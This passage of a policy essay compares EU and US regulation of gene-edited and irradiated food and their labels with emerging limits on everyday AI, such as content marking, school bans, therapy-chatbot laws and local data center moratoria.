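Gene editing made the EU's definition of genetically modified organisms harder to defend. Tools such as CRISPR, which researchers introduced in 2012, can change a single letter of a plant's DNA at a chosen place without leaving foreign genes behind. In 2018 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the definition covers plants made with these newer methods. Breeders could still expose seeds to radiation and sell the mutants freely, but a breeder who made one of the same changes deliberately needed full approval. Laboratories often cannot tell the two kinds of plant apart, so regulators could not reliably enforce the distinction.

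The Commission proposed a change in July 2023, and the EU adopted it on June 17, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants that breeders have edited or given genes from species they could cross them with. If the plant could also have arisen naturally or by conventional breeding, the law treats it like a conventional plant. A plant qualifies only if its changes stay within limits on their size, their total number and the number in any one protein-coding gene. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) gives that last limit as three. Other gene-edited plants still need approval, with lighter data requirements in some cases, and national governments may still ban growing them.

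The EU's new gene editing rules only partly shift regulation from the process used to make a plant to the plant's own properties. A plant with a gene from a species it could not cross with remains under the old law whatever its properties, so golden rice would not benefit. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) describes the change more broadly, as a move from process to product that large seed companies had long wanted.

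The treatment of herbicide tolerance is odder still. Parliament insisted that no gene-edited plant with this trait could count as conventional, according to EUbusiness. The lawmakers wrote in the preamble that such crops can encourage resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique," which is a sound product-based reason for control. But the exclusion applies only to gene-edited plants, and mutation breeding remains exempt. The change at position 653 therefore gets these treatments:

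| How breeders obtain the herbicide tolerance | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals or radiation | No approval as a modified organism | No approval as a modified organism | Assessment if the trait is new |
| Gene editing | Full approval | Approval, with adapted data requirements | Assessment if the trait is new |
| Gene transfer from an unrelated species | Full approval | Full approval | Assessment if the trait is new |

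Several groups won concessions. Seed bags must identify gene-edited varieties even when the law treats them as conventional, though food made from them needs no special label. Organic farmers may not use these varieties, but a farm will not lose its organic status over an accidental trace, as the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains. Patents caused the longest fight. Parliament had wanted to exclude these plants from patenting but settled for disclosure, a voluntary licensing code and regular Commission reviews.

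The reform passed partly because its supporters spoke of resistance to drought and disease and lower pesticide use, benefits that could appeal to people other than farmers. Fear had also faded. Verfassungsblog cites EU surveys in which few people worried about modified food, but notes that Europeans almost never find any in shops. The surveys do not show whether people have accepted the technology or only stopped thinking about it.

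Opposition to the rules continues. In April 2026 Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against them, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the Council of the European Union. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a lawsuit on September 2, and TASR's *PM Fico* quotes him saying that "we don't know what it could do to people." The consumer group SAFE (2026) supports the suit because it believes the law weakens consumers' rights and threatens organic farming. A German association of organic plant breeders and its allies have brought a separate case, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* on the campaign site GMWatch.

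The EU's rules on gene-edited plants took effect on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028, the European Commission says. Until then, a gene-edited tomato or wheat plant needs the same approval as Monsanto's soybean did. If the EU courts strike the law down before that date, the requirement will remain in place.

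## Labels on modified and irradiated food

Opponents of a technology can often get it labeled when they cannot get it banned. A label leaves the product on the market, and a politician can vote for it without deciding whether the product is dangerous, because its stated purpose is to let people choose. Campaigners may accept a label as a first step, and companies may accept it if they can keep selling the product. Lawmakers have since turned to labels for AI-generated images and text.

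Shoppers may infer that a required label on genetically modified food warns of a danger, because they know that governments require warnings on cigarettes and medicines. Economists call this a signaling effect, and it can help stigmatize a safe food.

Americans were arguing about labels on modified food long before any state required them. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Consumers Process Information at Heart of Debate Over Labeling* (2002), an opponent of mandatory labels predicted that manufacturers would simply ask suppliers for unmodified ingredients, which would "eliminate choice." Craig Winters, who ran a national campaign for labels, replied that supporters of biotech foods were trying to keep consumers uninformed.

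### Europe's empty shelves

The opponents' prediction came true in Europe. The EU began requiring labels on food made from modified crops in 1997, during the backlash that also led to the moratorium on new approvals. By 2003, shoppers in the EU and Japan could hardly find a product labeled as containing modified ingredients, the economists Colin Carter and Guillaume Gruère reported that year in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine.

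Manufacturers changed their recipes to avoid the label. Campaigners were already pressing supermarkets to drop modified ingredients, so the label was not the only reason these foods disappeared from shelves. But it made the supermarkets' promises easier to check, because any chain that kept the ingredients had to disclose them on its own packages.

Farm animals kept eating imported genetically modified soy, and shoppers kept buying their meat, milk and eggs without knowing it, because European rules do not require labels to disclose the feed.

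### From Vermont to a national label

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided in 1992 that modified foods needed no special label unless they differed materially from ordinary ones. Campaigners then sought state labeling laws, starting with ballot measures. In September 2012 a poll found 61% of California voters in favor of mandatory labels and 25% against. Opponents, mostly seed and food companies, then spent about $46 million, roughly five times what supporters spent, on a campaign that warned of higher grocery bills, and California's measure lost by 2.8 percentage points. *Consumer Purchasing Response to Genetically Engineered Labeling* (Thomas, Fan and Stevens, 2020) reports that similar measures failed by 2.2 points in Washington in 2013, and by 31 points in Colorado and 0.06 points in Oregon in 2014. The Oregon margin was 837 votes out of 1.5 million.

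Legislatures were more receptive than voters, but wary of acting alone. Connecticut passed a law that would take effect only if four other states, including at least one neighbor, passed similar laws and had a combined population of more than 20 million. Maine also made its law depend on its neighbors. Neither law took effect.

Vermont's legislature set no such condition when it passed Act 120 in April 2014, by 114 votes to 30 in the House and 28 to 2 in the Senate. From July 1, 2016, packaged food with more than 0.9% genetically modified ingredients by weight had to carry a phrase such as "produced with genetic engineering." Manufacturers that did not comply risked a fine of $1,000 a day for each product. The law exempted restaurant meals, meat and dairy products.

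Vermont's legislature complained, in findings quoted by Vermont Law School, that federal law did not require independent safety testing of modified foods. Its labeling law did not require testing either, but it helped shoppers who shared the legislature's doubts avoid the food.

Food companies did not want to print separate packages for Vermont, which has fewer than 650,000 people. They sued, and a judge refused to suspend the state's labeling law. They also lobbied Congress for a bill to ban state labeling requirements and leave labels voluntary, but it failed in the Senate in March 2016. Within days General Mills, Kellogg's and other companies announced they would label products nationwide. Some firms stopped shipping to Vermont instead, and one grocery chain there expected to lose more than 3,000 products.

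Congress then passed a compromise, which President Obama signed on July 29, 2016, four weeks after the Vermont labels became mandatory. The law gave companies one national rule in place of the state laws, and it gave supporters of labels a federal requirement that the industry had fought for years. Many campaigners opposed the bill because it let companies put the information behind a QR code, which shoppers have to scan with a phone.

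The U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) wrote the detailed labeling rule, which took full effect in January 2022. Companies had to use the word "bioengineered," which few shoppers knew, and could choose between printed text, a small round symbol, a QR code or an invitation to send a text message. The rule allows accidental traces of up to 5% of an ingredient, compared with 0.9% in Europe. It also exempted oils, sugars and other ingredients refined until no test could detect modified genetic material. USDA investigates only when somebody complains, according to IPM Newsroom's *GMO food labeling has been required in the U.S. for a year*.

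### The courts reopen the compromise

In 2020 the grocery chain Natural Grocers, the Center for Food Safety and others sued over the federal rule on disclosing bioengineered food. On October 31, 2025, a federal appeals court ruled for them on two of three points (Begley, Schultz and Howard, 2026, *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape*). The judges held that failing to detect modified material does not prove a food has none, because the result depends on how sensitive the test is. They also rejected QR codes and text messages as stand-alone options because these did not give shoppers meaningful access to the information. But they let USDA keep the word "bioengineered."

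In August 2026 the trial court set January 1, 2028, as the date when both provisions lapse, according to Keller and Heckman's *Court Sets Jan. 1, 2028, Deadline for Bioengineered Food Labeling Changes*. USDA had asked to keep the digital options for another year. Inklebarger (2026), in *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028*, expects far more labels as a result, but the number depends on what USDA does next. The appeals court left the department free to set a minimum amount of modified material for labeling. Government lawyers have also called USDA's mistake technical and argued that the department could readopt the exemption on a different legal basis.

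Sugar beet growers have the most at stake. Most American sugar beets are genetically modified, but refining leaves sucrose identical to that from unmodified cane. A label on beet sugar would describe only how farmers grew the plant. Beet growers' associations joined the case on the government's side.

### Did the labels frighten shoppers?

Marco Costanigro and Jayson Lusk (2014) tested the signaling effect in two experiments with hypothetical purchases of two kinds of food. They showed some people a product with a label about genetic engineering and others the same product without one, then measured how concerned each group was about the technology. Any effect was too small to detect consistently. The Environmental Working Group, which campaigned for mandatory labels, publicized the result in *GMO Labels Don't Scare Shoppers Away* (2015).

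Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, studied the effect of real labels in Vermont. They combined 7,871 survey responses from Vermont and the rest of the country, collected at three dates before the labels appeared and two dates after. They compared the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere and estimated that the labels had reduced opposition to genetically engineered food by 19%.

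The averages, on a scale from 1 (most favorable) to 5 (least favorable), give a less clear picture.

| Survey date | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Opposition in Vermont peaked in March 2016, at the height of the fight over the law, and dropped sharply after the labels appeared. By March 2017 it was back to about its level of three years earlier, as was opposition in the rest of the country. The 19% figure comes from a model that assumes Vermont's opposition would have kept rising without the labels. A simple before-and-after comparison gives a fall of about 0.28 points, or 7%.

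The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed modified food, while other Americans said in an online survey whether they worried about it as a health hazard. Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any constant difference between the questions, but not a difference in how news affects the answers to each. The study is fairly good evidence that the labels did not increase opposition, and much weaker evidence that they reduced it.

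If opposition did fall, it may be because the labels gave people a sense of control. Another explanation, which Lusk suggested to Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, is that people saw the words on brands they already trusted and concluded that the ingredients must be fine.

Thomas, Fan and Stevens used sales records from about 200 grocery stores in Vermont, Oregon and Washington to study what people bought rather than what they told interviewers. In July 2016, the one month when Vermont's law was in force, sales of a labeled brand of soup fell 5.9% in Vermont relative to the other two states, according to Grow's *The Food Label Effect*. Sales of products with a "non-GMO" label rose 2.5% and organic sales rose 1.7%. After the law ended, soup sales recovered and the other effects faded. The soup carried the same label in all three states, so the drop probably came from the publicity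 around the law in Vermont.

Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*, also found that publicity mattered more than the label. They compared breakfast cereal sales in Vermont with sales in a weighted mix of Maine counties with similar past cereal purchases. Vermonters began buying more non-GMO cereal after the labeling bill first passed the House in 2013, three years before labels became mandatory. Sales did not change detectably when the labels arrived. In the states that debated labeling, new non-GMO cereals would have had a 29% lower market share without the surge of interest in the topic. The surge raised their share even where the measure failed.

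These effects are far smaller than surveys had suggested. Across many earlier studies, people offered on average to pay over 40% more for unmodified food, but most of those studies used hypothetical choices or laboratory experiments. Kim, Kim and Arora (2022), in *How GMO Labels Affect Customer Decision Making with Food Purchases*, still expect labels on modified food to reduce its sales, partly because a label draws attention away from price.

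Data on the federal label are scarcer. USDA is funding a $799,481 study, running until August 2027, of how the label affects sales, according to the University of Kentucky's *A Comprehensive Study of Non-GMO and Bioengineered Disclosures*.

### Why American companies kept the ingredients

European manufacturers could avoid the label cheaply because modified crops were still rare in 1997. By the time Vermont acted, American farmers had grown them for twenty years, and they covered the vast majority of the country's corn, soybean, canola and sugar beet acreage (Jaffe and Kuzma, 2021, *New Bioengineered (aka GM) Food Disclosure Law*). Avoiding modified crops meant finding a separate supply for hundreds of ingredients. A label that appears on much of the food in a supermarket also doesn't single out any brand.

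Some American companies behaved like European ones when a substitute was easy to find. In 2015 Hershey switched some of its best-known chocolates from beet sugar to cane sugar because customers wanted products without modified ingredients.

The wording also differed. European packages had to carry the words "genetically modified," while the federal rule let American companies use an unfamiliar word or a QR code. American shoppers also had not lived through the mad cow scandal. Because these differences would all have pushed companies in the same direction, the comparison cannot show how much each mattered, but the price of substitutes explains why companies made their choices. If more American products need a plain printed label in 2028, makers of refined foods will face the same choice again.

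### What "non-GMO" labels do

Companies may also label products that contain no modified ingredients. The best-known American label, the nonprofit Non-GMO Project's butterfly, appeared in 2010, and by 2019 sales of foods labeled non-GMO exceeded $26 billion, according to Chicago Booth's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales*. These labels help people avoid modified food, and those people pay most of the cost of separating the crops. Adalja and colleagues think the mandatory label had so little effect because the shoppers who cared were already using the butterfly.

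A voluntary "not GM" label can spread stigma by implying that something is wrong with unlabeled products. Some companies put the Non-GMO Project's butterfly label on salt, which has no genes to modify. The evidence that these labels hurt demand for unlabeled products is mixed. In an experiment where more than 1,300 people chose among strawberries, apples and potatoes, a "not GM" label did not reduce demand for unlabeled produce, while a "GM" label on one product made the unlabeled ones more attractive.

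*What labelling policy for consumer choice?* (Gruère, Carter and Farzin, 2008) contrasts Canada's purely voluntary labelling of modified food with the EU's mandatory labelling. Many foods in Canadian shops contain unlabelled modified ingredients, but Canadians who want to avoid them can buy organic or non-GMO food. Europeans willing to buy a cheaper modified product can rarely find one.

### Irradiated food

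Irradiation offers shoppers a clearer benefit than herbicide-tolerant soy did, because it kills bacteria that make people sick. A machine or a radioactive source exposes the food to gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams, which break up the DNA of microbes such as *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. The food does not become radioactive, but it loses some vitamins, and fatty meat can develop an odd smell or taste. In 1981 experts convened by the World Health Organization and two other United Nations agencies concluded that food treated with up to 10 kilograys posed no toxic hazard. American rules set a lower limit for ground beef.

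In 2001 Robert Tauxe of the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that irradiating half of the country's poultry, ground beef, pork and processed meat would prevent nearly 900,000 infections and 350 deaths a year.

In 1958 the US Congress classified sources of radiation used on food as food additives, so the FDA must approve each use. Since 1986 the agency has required irradiated foods in shops to carry the words "treated with radiation" or "treated by irradiation" and a green symbol called the Radura, which resembles a plant inside a broken circle. A Dutch irradiation plant had used the symbol in the 1960s as a mark of quality. The FDA approved irradiation for poultry in 1990 and for red meat in 1997, after contaminated hamburgers killed four children.

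Very little American meat is irradiated. In the early 2000s a company called SureBeam irradiated ground beef for several supermarket chains, but it went bankrupt in January 2004. That same month, schools could start ordering irradiated beef through the federal lunch program, but few did. The label was only one obstacle. Irradiated beef also cost more, some people disliked the taste, and SureBeam had financial troubles of its own.

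Spices are the main exception. American companies irradiate roughly a third of the spices they sell commercially, mostly for use in processed foods. The FDA does not require a label on a food that merely contains an irradiated ingredient. This suggests that the label matters, but companies also have a stronger reason to irradiate spices because the usual alternative is a toxic gas.

The economists John Fox, Dermot Hayes and Jason Shogren (2002) had people bid real money to exchange an ordinary pork sandwich for one made with irradiated pork. A favorable description of irradiation raised the bids and an unfavorable one lowered them. When people read both, the bids fell, even though the unfavorable description was unscientific and came from an advocacy group. A company that explains irradiation may lose customers if its explanation prompts opponents to reply.

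The food industry tried to change the wording of irradiation labels, suggesting "cold pasteurization" or "electronic pasteurization." In 2002 Congress told the FDA to consider alternatives. Most people in the agency's focus groups had found such terms misleading because they seemed to hide the treatment. In 2007 the FDA proposed to require the label only when irradiation noticeably changed the food, and to let some companies apply to use "pasteurized." Consumer groups objected, and the agency never finished the rule. USDA had more success with "bioengineered" as the term for genetically modified food, partly because Congress had written that word into the law.

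Some opponents had a better argument than fear of radiation. Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that slaughterhouses would use irradiation to mask filthy conditions instead of cleaning up. The meat industry found other ways to reduce the danger. In 1994 USDA made it illegal to sell raw ground beef containing the deadliest common strain of *E. coli*, and meatpackers began testing their beef and washing carcasses with steam and acid. Infections with that strain fell in the early 2000s, so Tauxe's estimate overstates what the country lost by not irradiating meat. *Salmonella* in poultry proved harder to control, and Americans still rely on cooking to kill it.

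## Labels, school bans and other limits on everyday AI

More than a billion people use artificial intelligence, and most Americans are more concerned than excited about it. Americans have not avoided AI the way European shoppers avoided genetically modified soy, so they do not stigmatize it as a whole. But legislators and school officials have already begun to restrict its everyday uses.

### Disliked but widely used

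In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

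*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys of random samples, because the wording of a question can change the answer. All five found more negative views than positive ones. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. Even when Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In an October Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good."

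Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Answers to other questions have shifted more recently. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten Americans told Gallup and Bentley University in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

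Most other countries view AI more favorably. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to worry more about the future. Within the United States, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that adults under 30 use AI more often than those over 65 and are also the most likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. Unfamiliarity was partly the source of worry about nuclear power, but if it were the main source of worry about AI, frequent users should worry less.

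People therefore dislike AI in general more than they stigmatize it. High use is imperfect evidence against stigma, because some employers require AI and software companies add it to products people already had. But dislike alone is enough to make restrictions popular. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of respondents, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

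### Which uses people accept

Americans' opinions of AI depend partly on the task. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports a June 2025 survey that asked 5,023 adults whether AI should play a role in various activities.

| Activity | Share who said AI should play at least a small role |
|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70% |
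| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 70% |
| Developing new medicines | 66% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61% |
| Supporting people's mental health | 46% |

By contrast, 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love.

Europeans made a similar distinction in the 1990s when they accepted genetically engineered medicines and rejected engineered food. In both cases, acceptance depended on more than the danger. Most Americans accept AI for identifying criminal suspects, although police in Detroit and elsewhere have arrested innocent people after mistaken facial recognition matches. Fewer accept it for matchmaking, where a mistake usually does little harm. People seem to object most when AI takes over something they consider essentially human.

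Americans also care who makes the final decision in healthcare. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 78% would let AI translate for patients, but most of them wanted a person to review the result. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions. 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. In Kikuchi (2026), *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, 72% said it was very or extremely important that their doctor tell them about the use of AI in their care.

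### The penalty for disclosing AI use

A more direct test of stigma is whether people think less of the same work once they learn that AI helped make it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied a related question, whether people trust someone less for disclosing AI use, and found that disclosure lowered trust in all thirteen of their experiments. Ober (2025) gives three of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less for disclosing it.

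Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the wording was gentle, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text. Trust fell further when someone else revealed the AI use. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some, which fits stigma because these people would expect the work to be good.

Schilke and Reimann offer a different explanation in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They argue that people who disclose AI use seem less authentic, less committed to their work and out of line with normal practice, and their follow-up experiments support this. Someone who admitted handing the job to an intern might lose trust for similar reasons, so the loss of trust may have more to do with suspected laziness than with a feeling that AI contaminates the work.

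*Know Your Author* (2026) points out that much of the research on AI and creative work compares different works by people and machines, so the works themselves could explain any difference in ratings. Experiments with identical works avoid this problem. In one, described in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), 565 people rated the same paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when told that AI had made them. In another, people rated computer-written news articles less favorably than identical ones presented as human-written, although the computer's articles had scored higher for credibility when readers did not know the source.

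The effects on factual material are small. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For about half, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but it did not change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation.

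A useful AI label would make people doubt false material more than true material. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms, reports that labels on news and political content tend to lower its perceived quality regardless of how good it is, though they do little to reduce people's enjoyment of amusing videos. Among 433 Chinese adults who rated short health posts, an AI label made the accurate posts less believable and the false ones more believable.

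The penalty may be fading. In 440 experimental comparisons of how people respond to AI and to humans, published between 2002 and 2023, the average preference for humans fell from about 0.4 standard deviations in the late 2010s to about 0.1 in the 2020s. Where the AI performed better than the human, the preference was too small to distinguish from zero. But few of these experiments involved real behavior such as purchases. In the ad market, disclosing AI cut click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, according to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*.

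### Marks on AI content in Europe and California

AI labels are meant mainly to prevent deception, which can be costly. In 2024 a worker at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which AI imitated his colleagues. In Pew's 2025 survey, 76% of respondents said it was very or extremely important to be able to tell AI content from human work, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

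Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its text, images, audio and video so that software can detect that AI made them. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, a realistic imitation of a real person, place or event, must disclose it to viewers. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. Under a change that EU negotiators agreed in May, companies whose systems were on the market before then had until December 2 to add the marks.

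California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect on August 2, covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generative systems with more than a million monthly users. The systems' owners must embed hidden marks in this content, let users add a visible mark, and offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users the information in the marks.

Leaving text out of labeling rules is a weakness. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) combined experiments from 24 publications with 33,801 participants and found growing risks from text, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation*. People have found text more credible in recent experiments, but they have become more skeptical of false images and video. Labeling text might not help much, though. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues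 at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policy, and the arguments were just as persuasive when labeled as AI-written.

Neither law will stop a determined fraudster, who can remove the marks or use software that doesn't add them. If readers expect marks, they may trust an unmarked fake more. The marks are more useful to platforms and journalists who want to trace ordinary content that has lost its context.

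Both laws are process-based, meaning the duty depends on how content was made, whether or not it is false. An accurate diagram gets the same hidden mark as a fabricated photograph. So far the burden on low-risk uses is modest, because most viewers never see a hidden mark and the EU exempts routine editing. The burden could grow once platforms display the marks. Unlike the mark, the EU's exemption for reviewed text usefully gives publishers a reason to have a person check what the AI wrote.

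### Labels for human work

Some writers and artists have asked for the opposite label. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark that members can put on their books. The mark allows minor uses of AI, such as spell-checking, and relies on the author's word.

The mark responds to a real problem. In 2023 the writer Jane Friedman found books on Amazon falsely published under her name, which she believed AI had written. Amazon soon limited self-publishers to three new titles a day. Readers now voice suspicions of AI use in their reviews, and because Amazon's customers usually cannot check how a book was written, any author can be suspected.

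*Beauty Is Human* (2026) suggests why such labels might matter commercially. People tend to credit unlabeled works they like to human artists, regardless of who made them, so AI work can earn admiration meant for people. Nobody has yet shown that this reduces human artists' sales.

A "human-made" mark allows AI-written books to stay on sale, and the writers who want the mark do most of the work. But it can make readers doubt books without it, including those whose writers never applied, much as the "non-GMO" butterfly can cast doubt on foods that lack it. Readers may also not know which uses of AI the mark allows, which is awkward for a novelist who used AI to organize research notes.

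### School bans

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced limits on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles declared a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

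Supporters of school bans fear that students will let AI do the thinking that schoolwork is meant to teach. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A second group used a version that gave hints, prepared with teachers, instead of answers. These students did far better in practice than those without a chatbot and about as well on the exam.

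Opponents of bans can cite a study by Greg Kestin and colleagues, in which Harvard physics students learned about twice as much, in less time, from a carefully designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class with an instructor. But university students who chose physics are a poor guide to how eight-year-olds would learn. Bans may also widen the gap between children whose parents supervise their use of AI at home and children who use it alone, although nobody has good evidence on that yet.

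The broader research does not settle the dispute. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026), a Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

This evidence supports keeping answer-giving chatbots away from students who are learning basic skills. It is much weaker support for banning all generative AI, which would also remove tutors that withhold answers. But the proven benefits are small, so students in the early grades would probably lose little from a pause. Los Angeles's moratorium is harder to defend for its oldest students, who will soon use AI at work or in college.

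Districts also have limited reach because they control lessons and school devices but not phones at home, and companies have built AI into search engines and word processors. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later. A school board can act within weeks, which makes it a convenient place for worried parents to seek limits, but it cannot make a company redesign its chatbot to teach.

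### AI therapists and companions

In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI and set fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the patient's consent, note-taking. Nevada passed a similar law that year.

Other states regulated the chatbots instead. New York and California now require companies that run companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California also requires companies to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what companies do with users' data. The state also gives some legal protection to companies that test their products and involve licensed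 professionals in developing them.

The harm behind these laws is serious, but its frequency is unknown. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. Jared Moore and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to people in crisis. When a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York, some chatbots listed bridges. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure whether chatbots help these people or make them worse.

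There is also evidence that chatbots can help. In a Dartmouth trial of 210 adults, participants with depression who used Therabot, a specially built chatbot, for four weeks reported an average 51% drop in symptoms, more than people on a waiting list did. Researchers monitored the conversations and could intervene, which a commercial app may not do. Results for companion chatbots are mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In a four-week study by OpenAI and MIT of nearly a thousand ChatGPT users, the heaviest users ended up lonelier, but lonely people may have used it more.

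More Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who turn to them for loneliness, depression or stress, according to *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026).

The Illinois ban may have removed some of the safer products. The company behind Ash, a mental health support app, blocked users in Illinois, but residents could still describe the same troubles to ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as therapy. People who cannot afford a therapist, or who face a long wait for one, have the most to lose. Utah's approach addresses the danger more directly because it rewards testing, and the suicide procedures in California and New York apply to the riskiest conversations. Nobody has yet measured whether any of these laws has reduced self-harm.

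### What these limits leave to others

None of these measures controls how companies build frontier AI. A company can comply with all of them and still train a far more capable model without outside testing, use it internally or fail to protect it from theft. California's marking law applies based on a system's number of users, so it does not cover an unreleased model. School districts and the agencies that license therapists have no authority over training runs. The companion laws come closest because they require companies to watch for dangerous conversations, and similar monitoring could detect someone seeking help with a weapon.

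In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so the gap does not come from a lack of public concern. A parent who wants limits on AI in schools can go to a school board meeting, but no comparable local body decides which models a company may train.

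## Local bans on AI data centers

Residents often have a say over the data centers where AI computing happens, though they cannot vote on which models a company trains. Data centers are warehouse-like buildings full of computers, and the largest ones for AI can use as much electricity as a city. Hundreds of American communities have paused or banned new data centers, most of them in 2026.

### From town boards to Congress

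Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) takes these figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks political risks to such projects. The number of organized opposition groups doubled to 833 across 49 states, according to Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*.

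Counts of local bans differ, but all of them rise steeply. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reported more than 300 bans and moratoria since 2023, mostly in the Midwest and South and nearly all from 2026. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (Scripps News, 2026) put the total at close to 500 by October. Interconnected's *Fear of AI Bubble Could Pop the Bubble* gives a lower figure because it counts only active moratoria, which rose from 55 in April to 183 by August.

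In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62 stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for any data center that could use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until state officials finish a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects that to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that it also does not cover local permits, or projects whose applications the state had already accepted as complete.

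The New York legislature's bill would have gone further than Hochul's order. Passed on June 4, it set a one-year moratorium on data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ thought Hochul would probably veto the bill because she had issued her own order.

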